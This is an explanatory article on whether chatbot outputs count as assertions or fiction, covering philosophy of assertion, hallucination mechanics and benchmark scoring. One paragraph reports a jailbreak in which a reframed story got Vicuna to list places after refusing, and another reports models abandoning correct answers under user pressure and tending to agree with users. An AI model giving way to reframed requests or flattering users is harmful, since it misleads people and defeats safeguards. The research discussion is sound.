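# Are language model outputs narratives or factual claims? Judging their truth and quality

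## What assertion, narrative and fiction are

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. A narrative is a text that presents connected events in sequence, and fiction is text that someone offers for readers to imagine rather than believe. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that can look like any of these. What counts as a fault in that text depends on which of these it is.

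In a newspaper, the sentence "Engineers closed the bridge on Tuesday after an inspection" is a report. If the engineers closed the bridge on Monday, the report is wrong and the paper should correct it. In a novel about an invented town, the same sentence cannot be wrong in that way, but readers will object if the heroine drives across the bridge on Wednesday and nobody has reopened it. In a change log, which is a dated list of changes to a piece of software, "the bridge" is probably a component that links two systems. A colleague would check the entry against the code, and might then ask whether the design called for closing that component. In a chatbot's reply, the sentence could be any of these, because one user may want the morning's traffic news and another the first line of a thriller.

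The chatbot case is harder than the others because of how the text is produced. A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. It adds one of the likely ones and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Developers train the model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of existing writing that includes news reports, novels and change logs. The model can then continue almost any text in the same style, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. During post-training, developers make it into one by training it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks whose results a computer can check. The helpful assistant that users meet is a persona,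 a character in whose voice the model writes, and a prompt can specify a different one. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination.

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance, roughly what the words express, from its force, which is what the speaker does with them, such as asserting, asking, guessing or ordering. The same words can therefore have a different force in a newspaper than in a novel. A speaker can also say something true without asserting anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside.

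### Assertion

Philosophers have not settled what assertion is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017) lists six families of answer, one of which is that the word does not name any single interesting act. The three most relevant to machine-written text explain assertion in terms of belief, commitment and a norm, respectively.

On the belief account, which goes back at least to Kant, to assert something is to express a belief in it. But liars assert things they don't believe. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish therefore appealed to intention: the speaker intends the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think she holds the belief. But a suspect who repeats a denial under questioning, with no hope of convincing anyone, still asserts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, which surveys these accounts, presents a weaker proposal as more neutral, namely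 that speakers *represent themselves* as believing what they assert. That would explain why "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds absurd even though it could be true. However, actors on stage also represent themselves as believing their lines, in one sense of "represent", and it is hard to specify the sense that excludes them.

The commitment account defines assertion by the responsibilities a speaker takes on. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to taking a binding oath, which exposes the speaker to penalties if the statement is false. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili distinguishes two responsibilities. The speaker is accountable, so others may criticise her if the proposition turns out false, and she must answer challenges by giving reasons, pointing to her source or taking the statement back. A guess commits the speaker to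 less. Someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can dismiss the question "Is that true?" by replying that it merely seems likely, but someone who says flatly that Luca kissed Mara cannot.

Marsili adds a further condition, that the speaker explicitly present the proposition as true, to answer an objection Peter Pagin had raised to commitment accounts. Pagin used cases such as a person who announces that she hereby commits herself to the truth of the claim that there are black swans. She has taken on the commitment by declaring it, but she has not stated that there are black swans.

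Timothy Williamson started the third line of thought in 1996. Assertion, he proposed, is the act that falls under one particular rule:

> One must: assert *p* only if one knows *p*.

An utterance is an assertion if it is subject to the rule, even if it breaks the rule. Reinikainen points out in *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion* that a liar can still assert something they know is false. Several habits of conversation support the rule. It seems wrong to tell a friend "Your ticket did not win" merely because the odds of winning were tiny, and "How do you know that?" is a natural reply to an ordinary assertion.

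The rule may be too strict. Suppose a man says he has a cat at home, unaware that thieves took it an hour ago. He does not know that he has a cat at home, because it is false, but it was surely proper for him to say so. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a schoolteacher named Stella firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution, and she teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not know this, because she does not believe it, yet her statement also seems proper. Cases like these have led Lackey and others to a weaker norm, on which a speaker needs good justification for a statement but does not need to know that it is true.

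Some experiments suggest that an assertion must be true, others that it need only be justified. John Turri told participants about Maria, who wrongly thinks she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has it. Most said no, which fits the first view. Markus Kneer, and separately Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel, asked whether such a statement was permissible or appropriate, and most participants accepted well-supported falsehoods. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which participants had read as asking what would serve Maria's aims. When they ruled out that reading, answers to Turri's own stories fit the justification norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest studies favor that norm but do not settle the question.

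The differences between these accounts hardly matter for the reporter at the bridge, who believes what she writes, stands behind it and has an inspection report in hand, but they matter a great deal for a speaker that may hold no beliefs and that nobody can meaningfully blame. The commitment account is probably the most practical of the three for readers, since it identifies what they lose when there is no assertion, namely someone they can ask for reasons or a retraction.

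### Narrative is a form, fiction a status

A text is a narrative if it sets out connected events in order, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose. Scholars of narrative long concentrated on novels and short stories, but *Narrative Factuality* (Fludernik and Ryan, 2020) is a handbook on the use of narrative to convey true and reliable information. The reference article *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* treats narrative and fiction as "intersecting categories". A novel is both, while a history of the conquest of Peru is narrative but factual. A description of a unicorn is fictional but tells no story, and a table of bridge inspections is neither narrative nor fiction. A false text is not necessarily fiction, since it may be a lie or an honest error.

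There are two influential answers to the question of what makes a text fiction. *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975) compares a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan, about officials who had rejected an idea of President Nixon's, with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters in a Dublin garden in 1916. Shanahan commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it. She must be able to give evidence for it, and it must not already be obvious to everyone. None of this applies to Murdoch, so she has made no mistake if no such officer ever lived.

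Searle argues that Murdoch *pretends* to assert, with no intent to deceive. He contrasts pretending to be Nixon to fool the Secret Service into opening the White House doors with pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades. Fiction is like the charades. Shared conventions suspend the usual commitments of assertion, but the words keep their ordinary meanings, so readers don't have to learn new ones to understand a novel. It follows that only the author's intentions, and no feature of wording or grammar, mark a text as fiction.

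Searle also offers a test for individual sentences, which is to ask what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake in writing about a Dr Watson who never lived, but he did make one if Holmes and Watson walk from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route. Searle counts Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* as a genuine assertion, even though it appears in a novel. A person who says that Watson got married is asserting something true about the stories, which anyone can check by reading them. Users ask chatbots for all of these kinds of sentences, often in the same conversation.

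Kendall Walton's account of fiction, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), starts from the audience. Suppose children in a garden agree to treat tree stumps as bears. Each stump is then a prop, which Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, defines as a real object that makes something true in the make-believe world. Semeijn (2023) uses the same game to explain how the rules generate such truths. Wherever there is a stump, the players are to imagine a bear, even if the stump is hidden under leaves and no child has noticed it. For Walton, a novel is a prop whose function is to prescribe what its readers imagine, and anything with that function is fiction. On this view, even cracks in a rock could qualify if people used them that way. Because the account does not require an author's intentions, it is attractive when the author is a machine, and the philosophers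 Mallory and Ruyant have since applied it to chatbots.

Walton's definition makes fiction a very wide category. He allows that a history as vivid as Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* may prescribe imagining, whether or not the reader also believes it, and so count as fiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), many critics reject this because an exciting history is still a history; Stacie Friend calls Walton's category "walt-fiction" to distinguish it from the ordinary one. Gregory Currie's narrower definition, unlike Walton's, depends on the author's intention. The author must intend readers to make believe the content by recognising that intention, and any truth in the content must be accidental. But many novels contain accurate history based on research, so Currie has to treat most fictional works as a patchwork of fiction-making and assertion.

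"Jimmy's World", an article that Janet Cooke published in the *Washington Post* in 1980, is a hard case for all sides. She had made up much of it, and she later returned the Pulitzer Prize it won. Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction by the author's inventiveness, calls it fiction masquerading as fact. On speech-act accounts, it is non-fiction, because Cooke asserted what she had invented. This second view fits better with how readers reacted, since they complained that she had made things up, and nobody complains about that in Iris Murdoch's novels. A hallucinated answer to a factual question is like Cooke's article in that being invented does not make it a story, though it is much less clear whether anyone *asserted* it.

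A history book is a narrative through which a historian makes factual claims, so "Narrative or factual claim?" is a poor question to ask of a text. "Fiction or assertion?" is closer to a real choice, though it works better for single statements than for whole books, as Tolstoy's opening line shows, and some utterances, such as the microphone test, are neither.

### Four standards of judgement

Readers judge texts by several standards, and a text can meet one while failing the rest. The main standard for assertions is truth, which means that the words match the world. Truth also applies to fiction when an author sets out to depict real places or history, as with the route to Paddington.

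Internal coherence is agreement among the parts of a text. Searle argues that it has no universal criterion because it depends on the understanding between author and reader. Billy Pilgrim can reach the planet Tralfamadore in a microsecond without making *Slaughterhouse-Five* incoherent, but the same trip would make a Sherlock Holmes story incoherent. Coherence is weak evidence of truth, and weaker still in the output of a system trained to continue text plausibly.

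Computer code is correct if it meets its specification, a statement of what the program should do. Searle compares the script of a play to a cake recipe, which is a set of instructions for doing something. A program is also a set of instructions, and people don't ask whether instructions are true. The entries in a program's change log, however, are claims about what somebody did, so they can be false even when the program runs perfectly.

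Texts can also be judged by their quality for a reader. *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* contrasts a novel with a philosopher's thought experiment. Specialists check a thought experiment's logic and call it conclusive or faulty. A novel succeeds or fails by how well it draws readers in and how rich its world is, though it can also be praised or faulted for its consistency and plausibility. The same flaw can matter more under one standard than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fiction, bias and departures from fact lower the value of Macaulay's *History of England* as history but do not harm *War and Peace* in the same way.

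Three questions about language models remain open at this point. The first is what kind of act, if any, a model's output is. It could be an assertion by the model, an assertion on behalf of the company that runs it, a prop in a game of make-believe, or none of these. The second is what happens to an analysis when the prompt supplies a premise, such as that the bridge will stay shut until June, and the model builds on it without checking. The third is whether a model can judge the quality of writing, including its own.

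## How a language model produces true and invented statements

A language model produces true and invented statements the same way, by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model gives each possible token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

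The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a text made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, with the vertical bar meaning "given",

> P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user types "The chemical symbol for gold is". The training text contained this fact many times, so the model might give "Au" a probability of 0.99 (a made-up figure). Nearly every run will then produce the right answer.

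Suppose the user asks for a study of how salt corrodes bridge cables, and the model learned of no such study in training. It did learn from a huge number of other citations, so it can still assign probabilities to each part of a new one. It might give 0.05 to "Chen" as the author, then 0.1 to "2014" as the year, then 0.02 to a suitable title as a whole. The probability of that exact citation is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02, or one in ten thousand. But almost all the other likely continuations are also invented citations, so the user will very probably get an invented one, and a second run will probably give a different one.

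In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

A language model can invent statements even when it doesn't pick tokens at random. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the model choose the most likely tokens more often. With no randomness, a model citing a nonexistent study would still supply the most likely surname for its author, and the user would get the same invented citation every time. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of models in multi-turn conversations, found that hallucination rates hardly changed with temperature.

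### The fiction machine

In *Borges and AI*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2023) describe this process with an image from the stories of Jorge Luis Borges. An infinite collection holds every text that a person could read and at least roughly understand, including books nobody has written. A machine reads the words on a paper tape, finds a random place in the collection where the same words occur, prints the word that follows, and repeats the process. Bottou and Schölkopf call this a perfect language model, which real ones approximate.

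Each word a language model generates narrows down what can follow. If the text mentions Juliet, she could be Shakespeare's heroine or a neighbour who loves cats, and later words have to fit whichever she turns out to be. According to "Borges and AI", truth and intention play no part in this, "only narrative necessity". The model fills out the story with statements from its training data, some of them false, and with inventions, some of which happen to be true.

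The text a language model continues includes the user's words, so someone who writes like a professor correcting a mediocre student will tend to get a mediocre student's replies. This is also consistent with a result in *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, where questions that assumed something false led every model tested to hallucinate.

In a later article, *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) argue that the ability to make things up is key to intelligence. We can know the facts of a battle, they say, but to understand it we have to imagine what would have happened in better weather or with different orders. We fill in those alternatives from what we have read, including novels, so in their view people are fiction machines too.

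In this picture "fiction" means coherent text that need not be factual, a much looser definition than Searle's or Walton's. The machine on the tape has no intentions, so it cannot pretend to assert anything, as fiction writers do in Searle's account, and a reply about train times is not normally a prop in Walton's sense. The picture also explains invention better than accuracy. Developers train real models on human-written texts, many of them accurate, and in an encyclopedia article about gold the continuation that best fits the text is also the true one.

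Bottou and Schölkopf describe post-training as an attempt to cut off unwanted branches of the story, and they show how a new story can bypass it. Vicuna, an open chatbot, declined to say where a man called Jack could find illegal goods. When the user said that Jack was a recovering addict who needed to know which places in New York to avoid, Vicuna listed some places. Bottou and Schölkopf suggest that we may need separate "verification machines" for matters such as train timetables, and they leave open whether post-training could turn a fiction machine into one.

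### What novels add to training

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) describes an experiment relevant to whether models invent things because developers train them on novels. Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one copy on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels.

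| Test text | Hidden words guessed correctly, Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

The small loss on Wikipedia is expected because the second copy had seen a quarter less Wikipedia text. But even on Wikipedia, the copy trained on novels did better at some words, including "you", "she", "could", "know" and "asks". It did worse on certain names, such as "Michelle". Roland and So conclude that a model learns from novels how to keep track of people through a text, and how characters talk and reason about what might be true.

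They also had both copies generate sentences. About half of those from the copy trained with novels contained dialogue. The copy trained only on Wikipedia wrote in the style of an encyclopedia. It wrote, for example, that "parliamentary elections were held in british india" on two dates in 1902 for the Lok Sabha, a chamber that first met in 1952. So a model can invent facts without training on novels, and its inventions then look like reference material. BERT is tiny by today's standards and fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. But current models can probably also invent facts without training on novels, because this depends only on learning what plausible text looks like.

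### Why models guess

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof links generating answers to the apparently easier task of classifying them. Say that each question has |V| valid answers, counting "I don't know" as one, and |E| plausible wrong ones. The classification test is a mixture, half of it valid answers from the training distribution and half wrong answers chosen at random. A language model can take this test, because it gives every answer a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, the answer counts as labelled valid. The bound is then

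> generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model's own answers score above the threshold and how often real ones do. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the two rates differed, scaling the probabilities of the above-threshold answers up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

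The factor of 2 arises because each mistake counts for more in generation than in classification. If the model labels a wrong answer valid, it has given that answer a probability above 1/|E| and will generate it at that rate. The same answer makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, because all the wrong answers share half of the test equally. The model can also label valid answers invalid by giving them too little probability. Because δ is small, it must still produce low-probability answers about as often as they occur in real text. Valid answers can make up very little of that output, so the rest is wrong.

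A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If a model misclassifies 10% of answers about birthdays, the rate at which it generates wrong answers must be at least 19.5% minus δ.

The classification error rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which appear many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used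 the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

Invented citations don't fit this explanation well, because most publications are mentioned several times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that the network simply stores titles less reliably than a database would. Poor representation also explains why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since models process tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

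Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Kalai and his co-authors say hallucination persists after post-training because of how developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy.

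Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. With t at 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points.

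The *Nature* version tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below come from comparing scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
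| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed at least a third of each model's wrong answers, and about two thirds for three of the models, but it also removed some right ones. A benchmark that counts only right answers would therefore score every model lower with the check. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty. But the models were still overconfident. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

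This is good evidence that common benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks are plausibly a main reason current models guess, since developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, but the experiment did not involve retraining any model under different scoring.

### Are invented answers more like stories?

If models invent by continuing a story, their invented answers might read more like stories than their accurate ones. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern in *Confabulation*. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to score how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three existing dialogue datasets. In all three, hallucinated replies scored higher on average than accurate ones.

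| Collection | Hallucinated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

But people wrote the replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models such as GPT-2. Only HaluEval consists of hallucinations by ChatGPT, and there the gap is 0.017, roughly a tenth of the usual spread between replies. The study also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but the link explained almost none of the variation. Sui and colleagues wanted to show that hallucination has some value because people use stories to make sense of things, but they acknowledged that they had not yet tested whether users benefit. Their result only weakly supports the fiction machine view, partly because some hallucinations, such as invented citations, are not stories.

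### Is ungrounded output the default?

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe generation as a random walk over a network of tokens, where each step follows a learned probability. Sampling settings change which paths are likely but do not steer the walk toward truth. They argue that ungrounded content is therefore "the default operational state", and that output is grounded only when the likely words happen to match the facts or an external mechanism constrains the walk.

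This is an accurate description of the sampling step, which doesn't involve checking anything against the world. But "happen to" makes the match sound like more of a coincidence than it is. "Au" is the likely continuation because many people who knew the symbol for gold wrote it down. If "default" means what the model usually produces, error rates can test the claim.

Current models are right much more often than wrong on questions of pure recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Its main index adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, while refusals leave the score unchanged. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best models scored slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as right. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 and answered 68% of the questions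 correctly, so it got about 22% wrong and declined about 10%.

These scores don't separate the effect of post-training from that of bigger models or better data. A slightly earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis gives clearer evidence of what training can do. The lowest hallucination rate in it, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That rate can't come from having more knowledge than other models, so MiniCPM5-1B presumably declines to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. Developers can evidently make declining the default, though a model that mostly declines is of little use. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that post-training also makes models inclined to agree with users, which is dangerous for a researcher who wants criticism.

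Error rates fall much further when the model can read the relevant data. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases by writing their own queries, with instructions to report only what the data showed. Most models' findings contained no unsupported information, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged about 4% of findings with unsupported information. Some of these errors came from medical records. A query had cut off a patient's list of medicines, and the model filled the gap with drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis, much as a model invents a citation by filling in what usually appears there.

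Models also invent names for software packages, the ready-made code that programs load by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named by five recent models did not exist. Searching the package registry would catch these errors. Web search also reduces hallucination in general, according to Kalai and his co-authors, but it does not stop a model from miscounting the letters in a word. When a search finds nothing, a model tuned to guess may guess anyway.

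So ungrounded output is the default only for the bare predictor. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors allow for external mechanisms, but post-training, search and tools are a normal part of the products people use. They reply that such additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They have a point, because readers have less reason to check as errors become rarer, and an added drug looks just like the real ones on the list. But a system that is wrong 4% of the time is also more reliable than one that is wrong 40% of the time, whether or not we say that it knows anything. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also hold that nothing inside the model separates true continuations from false ones. A later section covers experiments on models' internal activations that address this claim.

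### The status of the output

The way a model produces a sentence does not make the sentence fiction. People also speak one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and nobody takes this to mean they are telling stories. The same procedure produces a model's invented citation and its correct formula for gold, so if the procedure made one fiction, it would make both fiction. A student who asked for a source and got the invented citation can fairly complain, but that complaint is based on what the student asked for and how the system presented its answer, which cannot be read from the model's probabilities.

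Fluent and specific wording is poor evidence of truth, because a language model can produce a precise date or a well-formed title whether or not it is correct. Readers can judge a statement better by considering how often the fact is likely to have appeared in training, whether the system had a source to consult, and whether its developers rewarded it for declining to answer.

No one vouches for the result at any step in the cycle of calculating and picking tokens. Someone outside the cycle might, such as a company that sells the system as a source of answers. Whether that is enough to make the output an assertion depends on what assertion requires of a speaker.

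## Whether a chatbot's statements are assertions

Few philosophers accept that current chatbots make assertions, but those who deny it disagree about why. Some hold that a chatbot's words have no meaning. Others think the words have their ordinary meaning but are not assertions, either because the system lacks the intentions a speaker needs or because nobody can hold it to account for a false statement.

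### Reasons to think that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that philosophers should not dismiss their Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, which holds that chatbots can make assertions and that some of their current output qualifies. One reason is that giving information is arguably a chatbot's function. People use chatbots because enough of the answers are informative, and that use is part of why the systems continue to exist. On many accounts, assertion also aims at truth.

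Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and playing games. Researchers who worry about hallucination assume that a model sometimes presents things as fact, and they worry much less about false sentences in a short story that a user requested. Finally, like people who have asserted something, chatbots can give reasons for a statement, avoid contradicting it straight away and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. The commitment account defines assertion by roughly these responsibilities.

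Taking a statement back is weaker evidence of assertion than it looks. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite research from 2024 in which chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. A person who did that would be giving in to pressure, not taking responsibility for what she had said. Williams and Bayne claim only that such behaviour makes the case that chatbots make assertions stronger than the same case for a clock or a recorded message.

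### Whether the words mean anything

If a chatbot's output has no meaning, it cannot be an assertion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

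Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example to link meaning with intention. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention decided what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any mark could be used according to many conventions. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which usage she is following.

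These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and what she means depends on which one leads her to speak. A language model, they argue, has nothing comparable. It works on numbered tokens, which developers choose for efficiency rather than meaning, and it learns only which tokens tend to follow which.

Even if a chatbot's output has no meaning of its own, readers find meaning in it, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. The pretence can be useful. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies that a bat can, they assume that "bat" means the animal and learn something true.

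Stone and Stojnić reply that even a person's words can have a meaning the person didn't intend. If a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats", the answer loses the point because it is false, not meaningless, even though the contestant never intended to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text he wrote for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

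In their view, which word someone has used depends on the mechanism that selected it and on the word's history. The "racket" used in tennis comes from Arabic through French, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of sound. A model learns both words from human writing and selects between them, so its output carries their ordinary meanings. Similarly, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

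This account can also explain Sita's mistake, since her mind selected the word for the animal, and it weakens one of the arguments about models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whatever the word means, but this is true only at the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, the network then adjusts the vector to fit the surrounding words, so "racket" near "tennis" ends up with different numbers from "racket" near "banging".

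Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a stronger argument with a thought experiment. In it, a community writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means something very different by them. A model trained on that community's writing would be identical to one trained on English and would print the same words, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But this shows only that nothing inside the model fixes what its words mean. If meaning comes from the history of the words, as Stone and Stojnić hold, the two models' outputs could differ in meaning because their training texts did.

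The historical view also fits better with how people criticise chatbots, because calling an answer false assumes that it means something. However, Stone and Stojnić describe meaning as "a low bar" and treat whether the system asserts anything as a separate question. A chatbot's answer could therefore be false without being an assertion, just as someone testing a microphone can say something true without asserting it.

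### What a speaker needs in mind

On many traditional accounts, meaningful words count as an assertion only if the speaker has the right mental states. By Paul Grice's standard, one of the most demanding, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for the belief. Critics of the view that chatbots make assertions also object that chatbots do not understand their words and cannot hold beliefs.

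Williams and Bayne answer that understanding and belief come in degrees. A blind person can partly understand "red", and a model may too, from how the word connects to other words. They add that Grice's standard may be too high even for adults, who often rely on cruder habits in ordinary conversation instead of reasoning about one another's minds.

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models cannot meet any standard of this kind. His premises are these:

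1. No system can learn what causes what from statistical patterns alone, a claim he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.
2. Language models learn only from such patterns.
3. Understanding minds requires understanding causes, for instance that beliefs and desires lead to actions.
4. Asserting something requires an intention about the hearer's mind, and so requires an understanding of minds.

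It follows that language models cannot assert. Church records from Murcia in Spain illustrate Pearl's claim. Between 1600 and 1836, a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the church had held prayers for rain during the month before. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. But the correlation alone is equally consistent with the idea that prayer brings rain.

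Models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but Tiehen attributes this to a different mechanism from the one humans use. The weakest step in this argument is probably the premise that models learn only by passively observing patterns. That premise fits pretraining, but in post-training a model can run a program, see the result and try something else, which is closer to experimenting than to reading existing records.

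Another argument against chatbot assertion starts from the moral claim that cooperative conversation consists partly in a kind of respect that the participants owe each other. We do not owe this respect to language models, the argument goes, so they are not cooperative partners and therefore cannot assert. But a suspect who stonewalls the police is not cooperating either, and still asserts things. A defender could reply that we still owe the suspect respect, even if the conversation has broken down. The argument then depends on the moral status of language models, which is at least as hard to settle as whether they assert.

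Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether twelve models grasp the rules of assertion, using absurd-sounding sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The models, like people, accepted these less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions. In another version, a pupil called Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment. Acceptance then rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned step by step first. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 15 and 6 points respectively. So most of the models distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

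Zheng and colleagues then asked the models which sentences they could say in various situations. The models chose to state what they believed, even when the evidence pointed the other way. But when asked what situation a speaker might be in, they accepted situations where their earlier answers implied they would not have said the sentence. Many of the models' written reasoning steps mentioned Moore, the philosopher who discovered the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned it "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

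This is some evidence against Williams and Bayne's suggestion that chatbots have at least an implicit grasp of the norms of assertion. But the test did not include the largest commercial models, and people can also follow a rule in their own speech without applying it consistently to others.

### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, start from assertion as a social practice with norms. Their argument is roughly this:

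1. A system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative, and only if those who deal with it can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion.
2. Listeners can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it.
3. Losing credibility is not bad for current language models.
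4. Therefore, current language models cannot assert.

A model straight from pretraining doesn't meet even the requirement of having a descriptive function, because its outputs are only supposed to be likely text. Developers may be able to give it this function by training it further for correctness or for "groundedness" (roughly, sticking to its sources). Users can keep track of how reliable the resulting model is, and people's ratings can shape its behaviour during training, but the model still loses nothing if its outputs are false.

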